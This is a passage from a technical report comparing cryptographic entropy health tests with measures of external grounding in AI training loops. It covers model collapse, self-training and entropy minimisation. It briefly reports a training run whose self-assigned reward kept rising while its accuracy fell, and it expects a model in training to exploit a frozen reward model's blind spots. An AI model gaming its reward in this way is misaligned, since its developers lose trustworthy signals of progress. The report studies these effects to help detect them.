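Conditioning can hide a fault in the same way, so designers may test the conditioned bits as well as the raw noise, but not instead of it.

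Shortening samples before testing them can hide a large loss of entropy. Hill modelled a source with 16-bit samples and a min-entropy of 10 bits, then halved its entropy by making one value much more common. In a window that started with this value, the Adaptive Proportion Test had over a 99 per cent chance of raising an alarm at α = 2⁻²⁰. When Hill kept only 4 bits of each sample and recalculated the cutoff, the chance fell to about 1.5 per cent. Thousands of other values now shared the same 4 bits, so the common value's extra appearances were much harder to detect.

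General randomness tests, such as those in NIST's SP 800-22, are poorly suited to raw noise because they check whether bits are unbiased and independent, and healthy noise is often neither. A source that produces 1s 70% of the time would fail immediately, even though it supplies about half a bit of min-entropy per sample if its bits are independent, which conditioning could use. The same tests would accept the DRBG seeded with zeros, even though its output has no entropy.

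PQShield (2022), a cryptography company, argued that SP 800-22 should not be used to evaluate cryptographic generators and reported that NIST had decided to revise it. A health monitor must be based on what is normal for its own source. bunnie studios' *Monitoring the Health of Precursor's TRNGs* makes the same point from a hardware designer's experience and warns that NIST's tests are no substitute for a detailed statistical study over a long run.

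### What happens after an alarm

When a health test fails, the source must notify the program or generator that uses it. SP 800-90B allows different responses to intermittent and persistent failures. After an intermittent failure, which might come from a brief electrical disturbance, the generator may simply withhold output for a short time. The designer can set a separate cutoff for each type of failure, but must document the false positive probability of each cutoff.

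A source that recovers by itself might treat a permanent fault as a series of brief ones. The designer therefore has to show that the failures the source tolerates are very likely to be temporary, and that the tests will still detect a permanent fault. Once the source detects a persistent failure, it must stop producing output, but the system may support a reset. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give the example of remote equipment that has to keep working and that nobody can replace quickly.

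Kelsey and Mittmann describe several alternatives to shutting down immediately when a test fails. The source could run more tests, sample more slowly, or withhold output until the tests pass again. It could also keep sending bits to the generator but stop counting them as entropy. In that case, it might keep the results of the last 64 tests and shut down if too many had failed. Every design needs some point at which the source shuts down.

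OpenTitan's chip design, for example, tests noise in windows of 512 four-bit samples by default. If a window fails, the chip does not release a seed, but keeps feeding noise into the conditioning step while it waits for a window that passes. Two failed windows in a row stop the source and raise an alert. Software then has to switch the source off and on again, which repeats the start-up tests. A healthy source will rarely fail twice in a row. If the windows were independent and each had a one in a million chance of a false alarm, the chance that two given neighbouring windows would both fail would be about one in a trillion.

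To avoid a long wait for entropy after a reset, the chip can deliver its first seed after testing only 384 bits, instead of the 2,048 in a normal window. It sends a signal with each seed to show whether the seed meets the full standard.

### The German scheme

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) evaluates random number generators under two guidelines, together called AIS 20/31. Schindler's *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing* dates the first versions to 1999 and 2001. The current technical reference, version 3.0, appeared in September 2024.

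AIS 20/31 requires three kinds of test for a physical noise source. A start-up test checks for total failure and serious statistical weaknesses before the generator releases any numbers. During operation, a total failure test must react at once if the source breaks down and prevent the release of numbers with little or no entropy. An online test looks for smaller losses that still bring entropy below the level the designer promised. It may react more slowly, but must still react in time to protect users.

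The main difference between the NIST and BSI schemes is the choice of tests, according to the two agencies' joint comparison, *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026). NIST supplies two tests that any designer can use, while BSI requires designers to choose their own and show that they work. A total failure test may even rely on a physical measurement instead of the noise itself.

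For a physical source, the online test must fit a stochastic model, which describes mathematically how the noise behaves and how much entropy it contains. In *Update of the AIS 20 / 31*, Peter and Schindler expect the applicant to support this model with physical or engineering arguments, published research or test data. The rules are less strict for non-physical sources, such as system timings, because they are usually too hard to model this precisely.

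Kelsey and Mittmann work through an example with a tiny amount of americium-241, a radioactive metal. A detector registers about 14,800 particles a second and counts them in intervals of 0.2 milliseconds, so the average count is 2.96. The source outputs a 1 if the count is odd and a 0 if it is even. If the average count is μ, the min-entropy of each output bit is

H = 1 − log₂(1 + e^(−2μ)).

At the normal average, H is about 0.996. The designer promises only 0.98, which holds as long as μ stays above 2.14. The online test averages a batch of counts and raises an alarm if the result is below 2.49. This threshold is far enough from both 2.14 and the normal average that the test seldom stops a healthy source or passes one whose H has fallen below 0.98.

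With batches of 128 counts, which take about 26 milliseconds to collect, the test misses a bad source less than 0.5 per cent of the time and stops a healthy one less than 1 per cent of the time. With 1,024 counts, both probabilities are below one in a hundred billion.

A test of the output bits would be far slower. When μ falls from 2.96 to 2.14, the share of 1s falls only from 49.9 to 49.3 per cent. Kelsey and Mittmann calculate that a test would need 262,144 output bits, or about 52 seconds of data, to be roughly as reliable as the test of 128 raw counts. The faster test is possible because the designers know which physical quantity determines the entropy and can measure it directly.

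## What external grounding is and what happens without it

Unlike the americium source, whose particles can be counted, a training loop has no single physical quantity to measure. Its developers first have to decide which inputs connect it to the outside world. Defining these inputs as "human data" would exclude program runs, which can also correct a model, and include the model-written text that people often paste in.

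In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, Zenil (2026) counts a training signal as external if its correctness or origin is "determined independently of the model's current distribution". The word "current" allows text from last month's version of a model to count as external to this month's version. To exclude such text, this report defines an input as grounding a model in a subject if the input's content depends on facts about that subject that neither the model nor its predecessors determined.

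The definition can be applied by asking whether an input would change if the facts changed while the model and everything it has written stayed the same. A thermometer reading is external grounding because it would change with the temperature, but the model's own summary of last year's readings is not, because it would stay the same. Mathematical facts cannot change, so an input about mathematics qualifies if it could contradict the model for reasons outside the model's control. Random characters are not external grounding because they do not depend on the facts.

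### Hard cases

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. Even if the model writes every proof, it cannot change the checker's verdict, so the checker provides external grounding for whether the proofs are valid. It does not test whether a formal statement means what a mathematician intended. If the model also chose the statements, it could fill its training data with valid proofs of trivial theorems.

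The rules of chess work in much the same way for a system that learns by playing against itself. Zenil accepts such systems as externally grounded, but warns that they depend on a perfect verdict, which open-ended tasks like conversation lack. This grounding also covers only chess, so a model could keep a false belief about physics through any number of games.

A frozen reward model is harder to classify. Reward models learn from human ratings and then score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Freezing one stops the model in training from influencing it. Its scores still depend on what the raters preferred, so they pass the test, but they cannot reflect anything that happened after the freeze. This makes a frozen reward model more like a seed than a noise source. If it misjudges a kind of answer that the raters never saw, nothing in the loop will reveal the mistake, and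 Zenil expects the model in training to exploit it. Developers would close the loop if they kept retraining the reward model on the other model's answers without new ratings.

Another company's model does not descend from the first model, but it may have learned from the first model's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such relationships as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Natural data and models that never update count as stable sources. A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and every model downstream of an unstable one collapses. In one of the paper's examples, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on real data mixed with text from one of the three. All four collapse, even if most of the fourth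 model's data is real.

The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators after unlimited rounds, so training on output from another company's model for a few rounds may do little harm. But developers who don't know what that model was trained on cannot safely count its output as external grounding.

Finally, a user might copy the model's earlier answer into a document that later becomes training data. The text then comes from a person, but copying it adds no facts, although the user's decision to copy it may add some. If the user ran model-written code, saw that it worked and published it, the decision depended on a real program run. If the user never checked the code, the decision shows little more than that the answer looked good. A developer who sees only the published text cannot tell these cases apart. The problem extends to data that developers buy as human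 work, since Wu, Zhou and Su cite evidence that model-written text has entered the annotations of paid crowd workers.

### How a closed loop loses variety

A small example, made up for this report, shows the basic mechanism. Suppose a training set contains 100 texts, all different, and the model learns to reproduce them perfectly, each with probability 1/100. The next model trains on 100 texts drawn at random from the first model's output. Any given text misses one draw with probability 99/100, so it misses all of them with probability

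(99/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

On average, about 37 of the 100 texts disappear in the first round. The fraction lost is almost the same for any large number of samples N, because (1 − 1/N)ᴺ approaches 1/e, or about 0.368. Later models cannot recover the lost texts, because they are trained only on what earlier models produced.

Overall diversity falls much more slowly. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measures it as the probability that two randomly chosen items differ:

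H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of item i. Suppose someone picks two texts at random from the new training set and may pick the same one twice. The two picks land on the same text with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the previous model, which differ with probability H. The expected diversity of the new set is therefore

(1 − 1/N) × H.

With 100 texts, the round that eliminates 37 of them reduces diversity by only 1 per cent, and diversity takes 69 rounds to halve. With a million texts, halving would take about 693,000 rounds, but a text that appeared once would still have a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round. A monitor that tracked only this overall measure of diversity would therefore miss most of the early damage.

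Biologists call this process genetic drift, the loss of rare variants in a finite population. Gilestro tested how closely real networks follow the formula for drift. Two sequence-generating networks lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost diversity faster because it favoured its most common outputs, and it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

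The settings used to sample text from a model matter too. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that settings that favour likely words remove rare material before the next round of training begins. The formula also assumes that every round draws new random samples. The software fault that Liu and Han found broke this assumption by repeating the same draws in every generation, so diversity fell much faster than random sampling alone would explain.

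### How fresh data creates a floor

Now suppose that each round's training set contains n items from the previous model and m fresh items from the original source. The sampling loss is proportional to the diversity that remains, so it weakens as diversity falls. Meanwhile the fresh items keep pulling the mixture back towards the source. Gilestro shows that the two effects balance when the loop retains this fraction of the source's diversity:

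m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²).

The table gives some values calculated from the formula.

| Items per round | Fresh items | Fresh share | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 66% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 99.5% |

Any constant share of fresh data creates a floor, but the height of the floor depends mainly on the number of fresh items, m. When fresh items are a small minority, the floor is close to 2m/(2m + 1), which doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Ten fresh items therefore give about the same floor in a set of 10,000 as in a set of 100.

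The floor applies to average diversity and does not protect any particular item. An item that makes up one in 10,000 at the source will appear in a batch of ten fresh items about once in a thousand rounds. How much fresh data a real loop needs therefore depends partly on which rare material its developers want to keep.

### Three accounts of collapse

Much of the theory starts from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often hardly varies. It attributes collapse mainly to the sampling error shown in the 100-text example. Two other errors can add to it: the model may be unable to represent the data however much it sees, or the training procedure may fail to find the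 best fit.

When sampling error is the only source of error, a closed loop must end by repeating a single item. Once every sample is the same, the next model has nothing else to learn from. The probability that a given item is the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

They also analyse a model that fits a bell curve to some numbers, draws a fixed number of new values from it, fits another curve to those values, and repeats the process. The width of the curve shrinks to zero. Averaged over many runs, the squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the centre of the curve wanders. A closed loop can therefore become both narrower and less accurate.

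Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model, and a collection of Wikipedia text. The model wrote a continuation of each 64-token passage in the collection, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real collection had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original text, but performance declined only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of it.

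The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. They had lost variety and developed new errors. The experiment may exaggerate how quickly variety is lost, because it generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuations.

Chen's reservoir framework, published in December 2025, gives a condition for collapse and a condition for an entropy floor. Both are simple to state if the model fits its training data exactly. A sample of m items cannot have more than log₂ m bits of Shannon entropy, so a model that learns only from 1,000 of its predecessor's outputs has at most about 10 bits. This limit doesn't mean that the model will end with a single output, and Chen describes the result as a loss of richness. If a share λ of each round's training data comes from a reservoir with at least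 s bits of entropy, the model's entropy cannot fall below λ × s. For example, if a tenth comes from a 12-bit reservoir, the floor is 1.2 bits.

Chen subtracts a correction from the floor when the fit is imperfect, but this part of the proof is less secure because it assumes a limit on how quickly the slope of the entropy function can change. Shannon entropy has no such limit when some outcomes are extremely rare, as they are in a collapsing model.

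Zenil considers an increasingly autonomous system, in which the external share of the training signal falls towards zero. While that share stays above some positive level, the external data keep pulling the model's average back towards the true one. As the share approaches zero, this correction disappears and small errors accumulate as a random walk. Zenil also argues from information theory that a model cannot gain information about the original data by processing its own output.

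Zenil limits this result to models that learn to imitate a mixture of data increasingly dominated by their own output. It does not apply to a loop with a constant share of external data, fixed axioms or an external verifier. If the external share stays positive, an ideal model that could represent any distribution and fit it exactly would converge on the truth. The theorems also would not rule out a system that improves itself without human help while learning from laboratory experiments or program runs, despite the paper's subtitle, "The Singularity Is Not Near".

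The external share can also fall without any drop in the number of fresh items. If a loop receives ten fresh items in every round while its training set grows from 100 items to ten million, the external share falls almost to zero, but by Gilestro's formula the loop still retains about 95 per cent of the source's diversity. Zenil's argument about lost entropy assumes a fixed sample size, so a smaller share always means fewer fresh items. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) simulates an intermediate case in which the fresh share falls quickly but the sample size grows with the cube of the round number. The estimates never reached the truth, but they ended up closer to it than they began.

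### Keeping old data instead of replacing it

In many of the loops that collapse, each generation's output replaces the previous training data. Developers can instead keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this keeps the error of linear models bounded, whereas replacing the data lets it grow without limit.

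A rough calculation shows why. If the first round's sampling error is 1 and every round replaces the data, each round adds another 1. If round i uses i times as much data, all of it synthetic, it adds only 1/i, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … still grows without limit. If the new data join a pool instead, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the pool and adds about 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

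Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a pool that also receives new real data. The model fits a bell curve to the whole pool, with no labels marking which items are real. If all batches are the same size and a fraction gₜ of batch t is real, the curve converges on the true distribution if and only if the sum of gₜ/t is infinite. Any constant fraction above zero is enough, and so is one that shrinks like 1/ln t, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not. A loop that keeps its old data can therefore avoid collapse even as the external share of each new batch approaches zero, provided the share shrinks slowly enough.

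However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. If at least half of each batch is real, the error falls at or near the normal rate. With 10 per cent real data, halving the mean squared error takes 32 times as much data, and with 1 per cent it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. If every new item is synthetic, the error in the curve's centre stays between one and two times its initial level.

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator on small photographs. With every constant share of real images they tried among the additions, the generated images stayed better than they had been at the start, although they eventually stopped improving when the share was low. When all the additions were synthetic, the generated images never improved, but they did not deteriorate without limit.

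Keeping old data does not always prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) constructed distributions that a standard fitting method learns correctly from real data. The same method collapsed quickly when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only when error grows to infinity, so a loop that adds only its own output to its pool of training data can avoid it. Wu, Zhou and Su compare a model with one trained on the same amount of real data. By that standard the loop does collapse, because it stops improving while the model trained on real data would keep improving. A loop that has lost its external grounding may therefore stop learning without getting worse, and a monitor that checks only for falling performance might never raise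 an alarm.

### When a closed loop improves

Performance can even rise for a while in a closed loop. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies linear regression with more parameters than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, then labels new inputs for a second model, which labels inputs for a third, and so on. After the first round, only the inputs come from outside the loop.

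Each model passes on only part of what it learned. The noise is spread over many directions in the data, so it fades quickly. The useful signal may lie mostly along a few strong directions, so it fades more slowly. The error falls while the loop removes more noise than signal, then rises as the signal continues to fade.

To see the size of the effect, suppose there are twice as many parameters as examples, and the signal lies in one direction that varies 25 times as much as the others. In each round the noise error falls by half, while the signal loses about 4 per cent of its strength. With signal power and noise variance both set to 1, their formula gives these errors:

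| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.18 |

The third model is the best, and the sixth is worse than the first. None of the later models received new information about the correct labels, so the improvement came entirely from removing noise. The same pattern may not hold in a large language model, because its errors are often systematic and it may pass them on as reliably as correct information. But the result means that better scores in the first few rounds are not evidence of external grounding.

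### Learning with a checker

An external checker can supply corrections that a model cannot find in its own output. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that a learning loop is reliable only if at least one stage depends on something outside the model. When a model criticises its own answer, the same parameters produce both the answer and the criticism, so both are likely to have the same blind spots.

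Han and colleagues report no new experiments, but they cite earlier results that fit this view. STaR, a method that trains a model on its own reasoning only when the reasoning reaches a known correct answer, improved performance in arithmetic. Voyager, an agent that ran its own programs in an environment and learned from the results, gained new skills. Models that relied only on their own judgement to correct themselves often failed to improve, and sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. These studies used different models and tasks, so Han and colleagues propose comparing self-criticism with external checks using the same model and number of revisions.

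A proof checker is the clearest example of an outside check. It rejects an invalid step however persuasive the argument sounds, so nobody has to rely on the model's own evaluation of its proof.

Suppose a developer trained a model only on its own proofs, keeping only those that passed a proof checker. The model would have written all the training data, but the checker would ground that data in which proofs are valid. The variety of proofs could still shrink, because a checker rejects false proofs but does not bring back methods the model has stopped using. If only one proof in a training set of N used a certain method, and the next set contained N valid proofs drawn at random from the model's output, the method would have about a 37 per cent chance of disappearing.

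## Why entropy in a model's outputs does not measure grounding

Many developers already log the entropy of a model's outputs, so it would be convenient if that number could also show whether the model still had external grounding. The argument for using it this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A closed loop loses entropy.
2. Developers can measure the entropy of a model's outputs.
3. Therefore, measured entropy shows whether a loop has external grounding.

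The first premise is true of some loops in the long run. Zenil proves it for models that imitate limited samples of increasingly self-generated data. But diversity can fall very slowly. In the earlier example, a million texts took about 693,000 rounds to lose half their diversity.

Entropy is in one way easier to measure in a language model than in cryptography, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token and its developer can calculate the entropy of each choice directly. The result still depends on which outcomes count as different. A model could vary its wording a great deal without changing its answer. For example, "12" and "The answer is twelve" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) therefore groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

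Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. In practice, falling entropy does not reveal a closed loop, because grounded loops can lose entropy too, and steady entropy is not evidence of grounding, because other things can maintain it.

### High entropy without grounding

The easiest way to raise entropy is to increase the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

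Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.09 and Melbourne 0.01. The Shannon entropy is 0.52 bits. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and the entropy more than doubles to 1.12 bits. The answers are more varied, but the model has learned nothing about Australia and is wrong about three times as often.

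*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the general point that randomness inside a training process can change what the model explores but adds no information about the source of the data unless it is linked to something correlated with that source.

The variety is also smaller than it looks. Sampling software usually takes its random draws from a generator that starts from a short seed, often 64 bits long. If the weights, the prompts and every step of the computation are fixed, the seed determines every token. There are 2⁶⁴ possible seeds, so there are at most 2⁶⁴ possible outputs. A variable with K possible values has a Shannon entropy of at most log₂ K, so

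H(output) ≤ H(seed) ≤ 64 bits.

This limit applies to all text sampled from that seed, however long it is. Suppose a model writes a billion tokens and its next-token probabilities have an average entropy of 1 bit. A developer who added up the logged entropies would get a billion bits, but the whole text has at most 64. If the developer always uses seed 0, the text has no entropy. Finzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to synthetic data in general, since pseudorandom sampling produces it deterministically from the model and the prompts.

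A monitor with access only to the text could not detect this limit if the generator were cryptographically strong. A developer could remove the limit by choosing every token with bits from a noise source that met all of NIST's requirements. The text might then have its full billion bits of entropy, but it would contain no more facts than before.

### Random number generators inside training

Flaws in the random numbers that developers use during training can cause real damage, but cryptographic tests are a poor way to find them.

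Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and counts how often a classifier changes its answer. It uses these counts to calculate a safety margin, the amount anyone could alter the image without changing the classification. The calculation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. The researchers modified the standard generator in NumPy, a popular numerical library, so that the noise deviated slightly from that curve. With the most extreme change, the calculated safety margin for one image was 81 times too large.

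NIST's SP 800-22 tests easily detected that extreme case when given a million bits. A subtler flaw still made one margin 18 times too large, and the tests began to detect it reliably only in samples of more than 100,000 bits. NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for the three tests that detected it best.

Cryptographers need random numbers to be unpredictable, while machine learning engineers often need them to follow a particular distribution. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing for the distribution that the program uses. Engineers may even prefer predictable numbers, because a known seed lets them repeat an experiment.

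### Low entropy with grounding

A model that has learned the correct answer to a question should be nearly certain of it, so successful training on outside facts can lower entropy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with checked answers drives a model to put all its probability on one correct line of reasoning, unless developers explicitly reward entropy. A model that divided its probability among several correct lines would earn the same reward, so a reward for correctness alone neither requires this outcome nor prevents it.

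*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of loop directly by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on a set of maths problems in two ways. One run rewarded the model for matching the known answer. The other rewarded it for matching the most common answer among its own attempts, so nothing outside the model indicated which answers were right.

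Entropy fell faster in the training run without known answers than in the run with them. The run without them at first matched or beat the other on three maths tests, but later its accuracy fell while the reward the model gave itself kept rising. So an alarm triggered by falling entropy could have gone off while the model was still improving.

How fast entropy falls depends on much besides grounding. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that ordinary training settings and the diversity of the problems affect it. They trained a maths model on checked answers and compared its entropy with its test scores during training. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, was −0.89 on a coding test and +0.63 on an instruction-following test. In another run, they kept entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on competition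 maths still rose.

### Training a model to be more certain

In 2025 several groups made lower entropy the goal of training. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model only for lower entropy. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this matched or beat strong reinforcement learning methods that used 60,000 labelled examples.

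In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one maths problem for ten steps. The model wrote answers to the problem, and each step adjusted its weights to lower the average entropy of its next-token probabilities. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 53.0 to 78.8.

A made-up example shows how a model can improve this much without learning any new mathematics. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95. It completes the solution correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If training makes the most likely choice at each step even more likely, raising the probability to 0.99, the success rate rises to about 82 per cent. The right step was already the most likely one every time, and the model now makes fewer random errors. If a wrong step had been the most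 likely, the same training would have made the model fail more often.

He and colleagues work out the effect of the majority-vote reward. If the most common answer has probability p, the best possible response to one round of reward would raise that probability to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training resists change. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent would rise to 64, then 83, then 93 per cent in three rounds, whether or not it was correct. Real training moves only part of the way each time. They also trained the model on 25 problems separately, with low entropy as the only reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. Two of the other three changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

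The gains from entropy minimisation tend not to last. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, with only a small improvement in reasoning. As entropy fell, the models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often signal that a model is reconsidering its reasoning. In the one-problem experiment, scores also peaked early, at around step 10, and then fell while entropy continued to drop.

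He et al. tried five rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. Nearly all the settings they tested eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. Models rewarded for low entropy learned to repeat themselves, because repeating likely words lowers the average entropy.

The starting model matters too. Gao and colleagues raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, only from 23.6 to 24.3. The score of a model that had already been through reinforcement learning fell from 44.1 to 39.1. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, states that entropy minimisation is useful only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence is correlated with correctness. Entropy alone cannot show whether confidence is correlated with correctness,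 because someone has to check the answers.

The one-problem experiment did use some outside information. Gao and colleagues looked for a problem that the model solved on some attempts but not others, and they had to check its answers to find one. They also justified stopping at ten steps by showing that test scores peaked there. Still, choosing one problem from a million conveys at most 20 bits, far too little to teach a model mathematics. A later version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, reports substantial gains in a model trained from scratch on data carefully screened for test questions, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Most of the improvement probably came from knowledge the model already had but used unreliably.

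Training a model to be less certain can also raise its scores. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang set out to explain an earlier experiment in which a smaller Qwen maths model improved by 27.4 per cent on MATH500 after training that rewarded higher entropy and gave no reward for correct answers. If scores can improve whether entropy rises or falls, a change in entropy is weak evidence of where the improvement came from.

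### Unguessable bits and informative data

Cryptographic bits are interchangeable, but training data has to be about something.

In another example made up for this report, a loop adds a daily record of whether it rained in Oslo. One version of the loop reads a rain gauge, and another tosses a coin. If it rains on half of all days, and each day's weather is independent of the last, both sets of records have 1 bit of entropy per day. Both would pass NIST's health tests equally often, but only the gauge's records contain information about the weather.

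Mutual information captures the difference:

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W).

Here W is the weather, Y is the record, and H(Y | W) is the entropy left in the record for someone who already knows the weather. The mutual information is 1 bit with a perfect gauge, which leaves no entropy, and zero with the coin, which leaves the whole bit. The entropy of the records, H(Y), only sets an upper limit on how much we can learn about the weather from them.

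Estimating mutual information requires independent observations of the weather to compare with the records. No statistic calculated from the records alone can replace those observations. Similarly, a monitor cannot determine from a model's outputs alone whether they are connected to the facts they describe.

### The data processing inequality

Mutual information leads to a stronger argument against closed loops. Let W be some aspect of the world, X the data collected about it, and Y anything produced from X with no further contact with W. Then

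I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

By the data processing inequality, summarising X or training a model on it may lose information about W but cannot add any. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies the inequality to AI agents working from the same evidence. Their reports together cannot contain more information about the question than the evidence does, however many they write.

The inequality applies only if Y is connected to W solely through X. If a proof checker, a program run or a new measurement also affects Y, Y can contain information about W that X lacks. A developer has to know whether a loop is closed before applying the inequality, so they can't use it to find out.

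It also limits only the total information available, and a model may have extracted very little of that total. A second analysis of the same evidence may find something the first missed, so *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* warns against discarding every report after the first.

A more basic difficulty is that Shannon's theory ignores how much computation a task takes. The RSA number from the earlier example, 11,413, has only one pair of prime factors, so in Shannon's sense anyone who knows the number has no uncertainty about 101 and 113. By that measure, every RSA public key reveals its private key, however much work the factoring would take. The rules of chess likewise determine the best move in every position, so by Shannon's measure a beginner who becomes a champion has gained no information about which moves are best.

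Cryptographers rightly do not count computation as a source of entropy. Let x be the most likely value of a variable X, and let f be any deterministic function. Whenever X equals x, f(X) equals f(x), so f(x) is at least as probable as x. Applying f therefore cannot increase min-entropy. It also usually gives a key no protection against an attacker who can guess the input, since the attacker can apply f too. But a learner may need computation to work out the consequences of what it already has.

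### Information for a learner with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes limited computing power into account. Given some data X, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit. They then choose the one that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The two terms are the length of the program and the length of the data's description given the program. For the best program, the first term is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that a learner with that much computing power can find. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

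Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically strong generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and close to constant epiplexity, however long the output. Under the new measure, the stream therefore counts as random, as it would for an attacker without the seed, and contains almost nothing to learn.

The experiments tested the idea with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. Each dataset paired each random row of 64 cells with the result of applying one rule to it 48 times. The language models' task was to predict the result from the starting row.

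| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Progress during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Quickly reached the best possible predictions |
| 30 | High | Low | None |
| 54 | Medium | High | Continued to improve with more computation |

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. A developer who chose training data by its apparent randomness would have picked rule 30, but the models learned nothing from it.

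A rough but practical way to estimate epiplexity is to plot the model's loss, or prediction error, during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. A large area means the model kept finding structure that improved its predictions. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) compares epiplexity with an earlier measure, predictive V-information, which also allows computation to create usable information.

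Epiplexity does not measure grounding either. Finzi and colleagues explain that it measures structure regardless of content, so a model may learn much that is irrelevant to a particular task. Rule 54 produced plenty of structure without observing the world. A model that wrote a detailed, consistent history of an imaginary country might do the same.

### Loops that store computation

The essayist Gwern argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that training on a model's output can be useful because the output stores computation. For example, a developer can train a language model on many games generated by Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves. The games contain no information beyond the rules of chess, and a simple search program could find equally good moves if it had enough time. But the language model learns the results of Stockfish's search, so it can play fairly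 well without searching.

A model can also store its own computation. It might write many answers to a question and train on the best one, so that it learns to do in one attempt what previously took many. If a person picks the best of 1,024 answers, the choice adds at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of outside information. If the model picks, the choice adds no outside information, but training may still help if the model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them.

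In image experiments by Turgeman and Tirer, models trained with a low share of real data avoided collapse but eventually stopped improving. So Gwern goes too far in claiming that, because developers never throw away all their real data, findings about model collapse don't apply to any real training of language models.

Stored computation can help only with questions that the available information is enough to answer. More searching can improve a chess move because the rules determine who wins. AlphaZero could correct its own systematic errors because a bad strategy eventually lost games. Computation on last year's records cannot reveal whether it rained in Oslo yesterday, and a model that guesses wrongly may store the error as readily as a correct result. The same loop could therefore keep improving at chess while its knowledge of the weather went out of date, and its average entropy might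 not change.

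## Tests for models trained on their own text and labels

Entropy might give early warning of model collapse, but it cannot show whether a model's answers still depend on the facts. NIST's two tests are a useful starting point because anyone can calculate their error rates.

### NIST's tests applied to a model's answers

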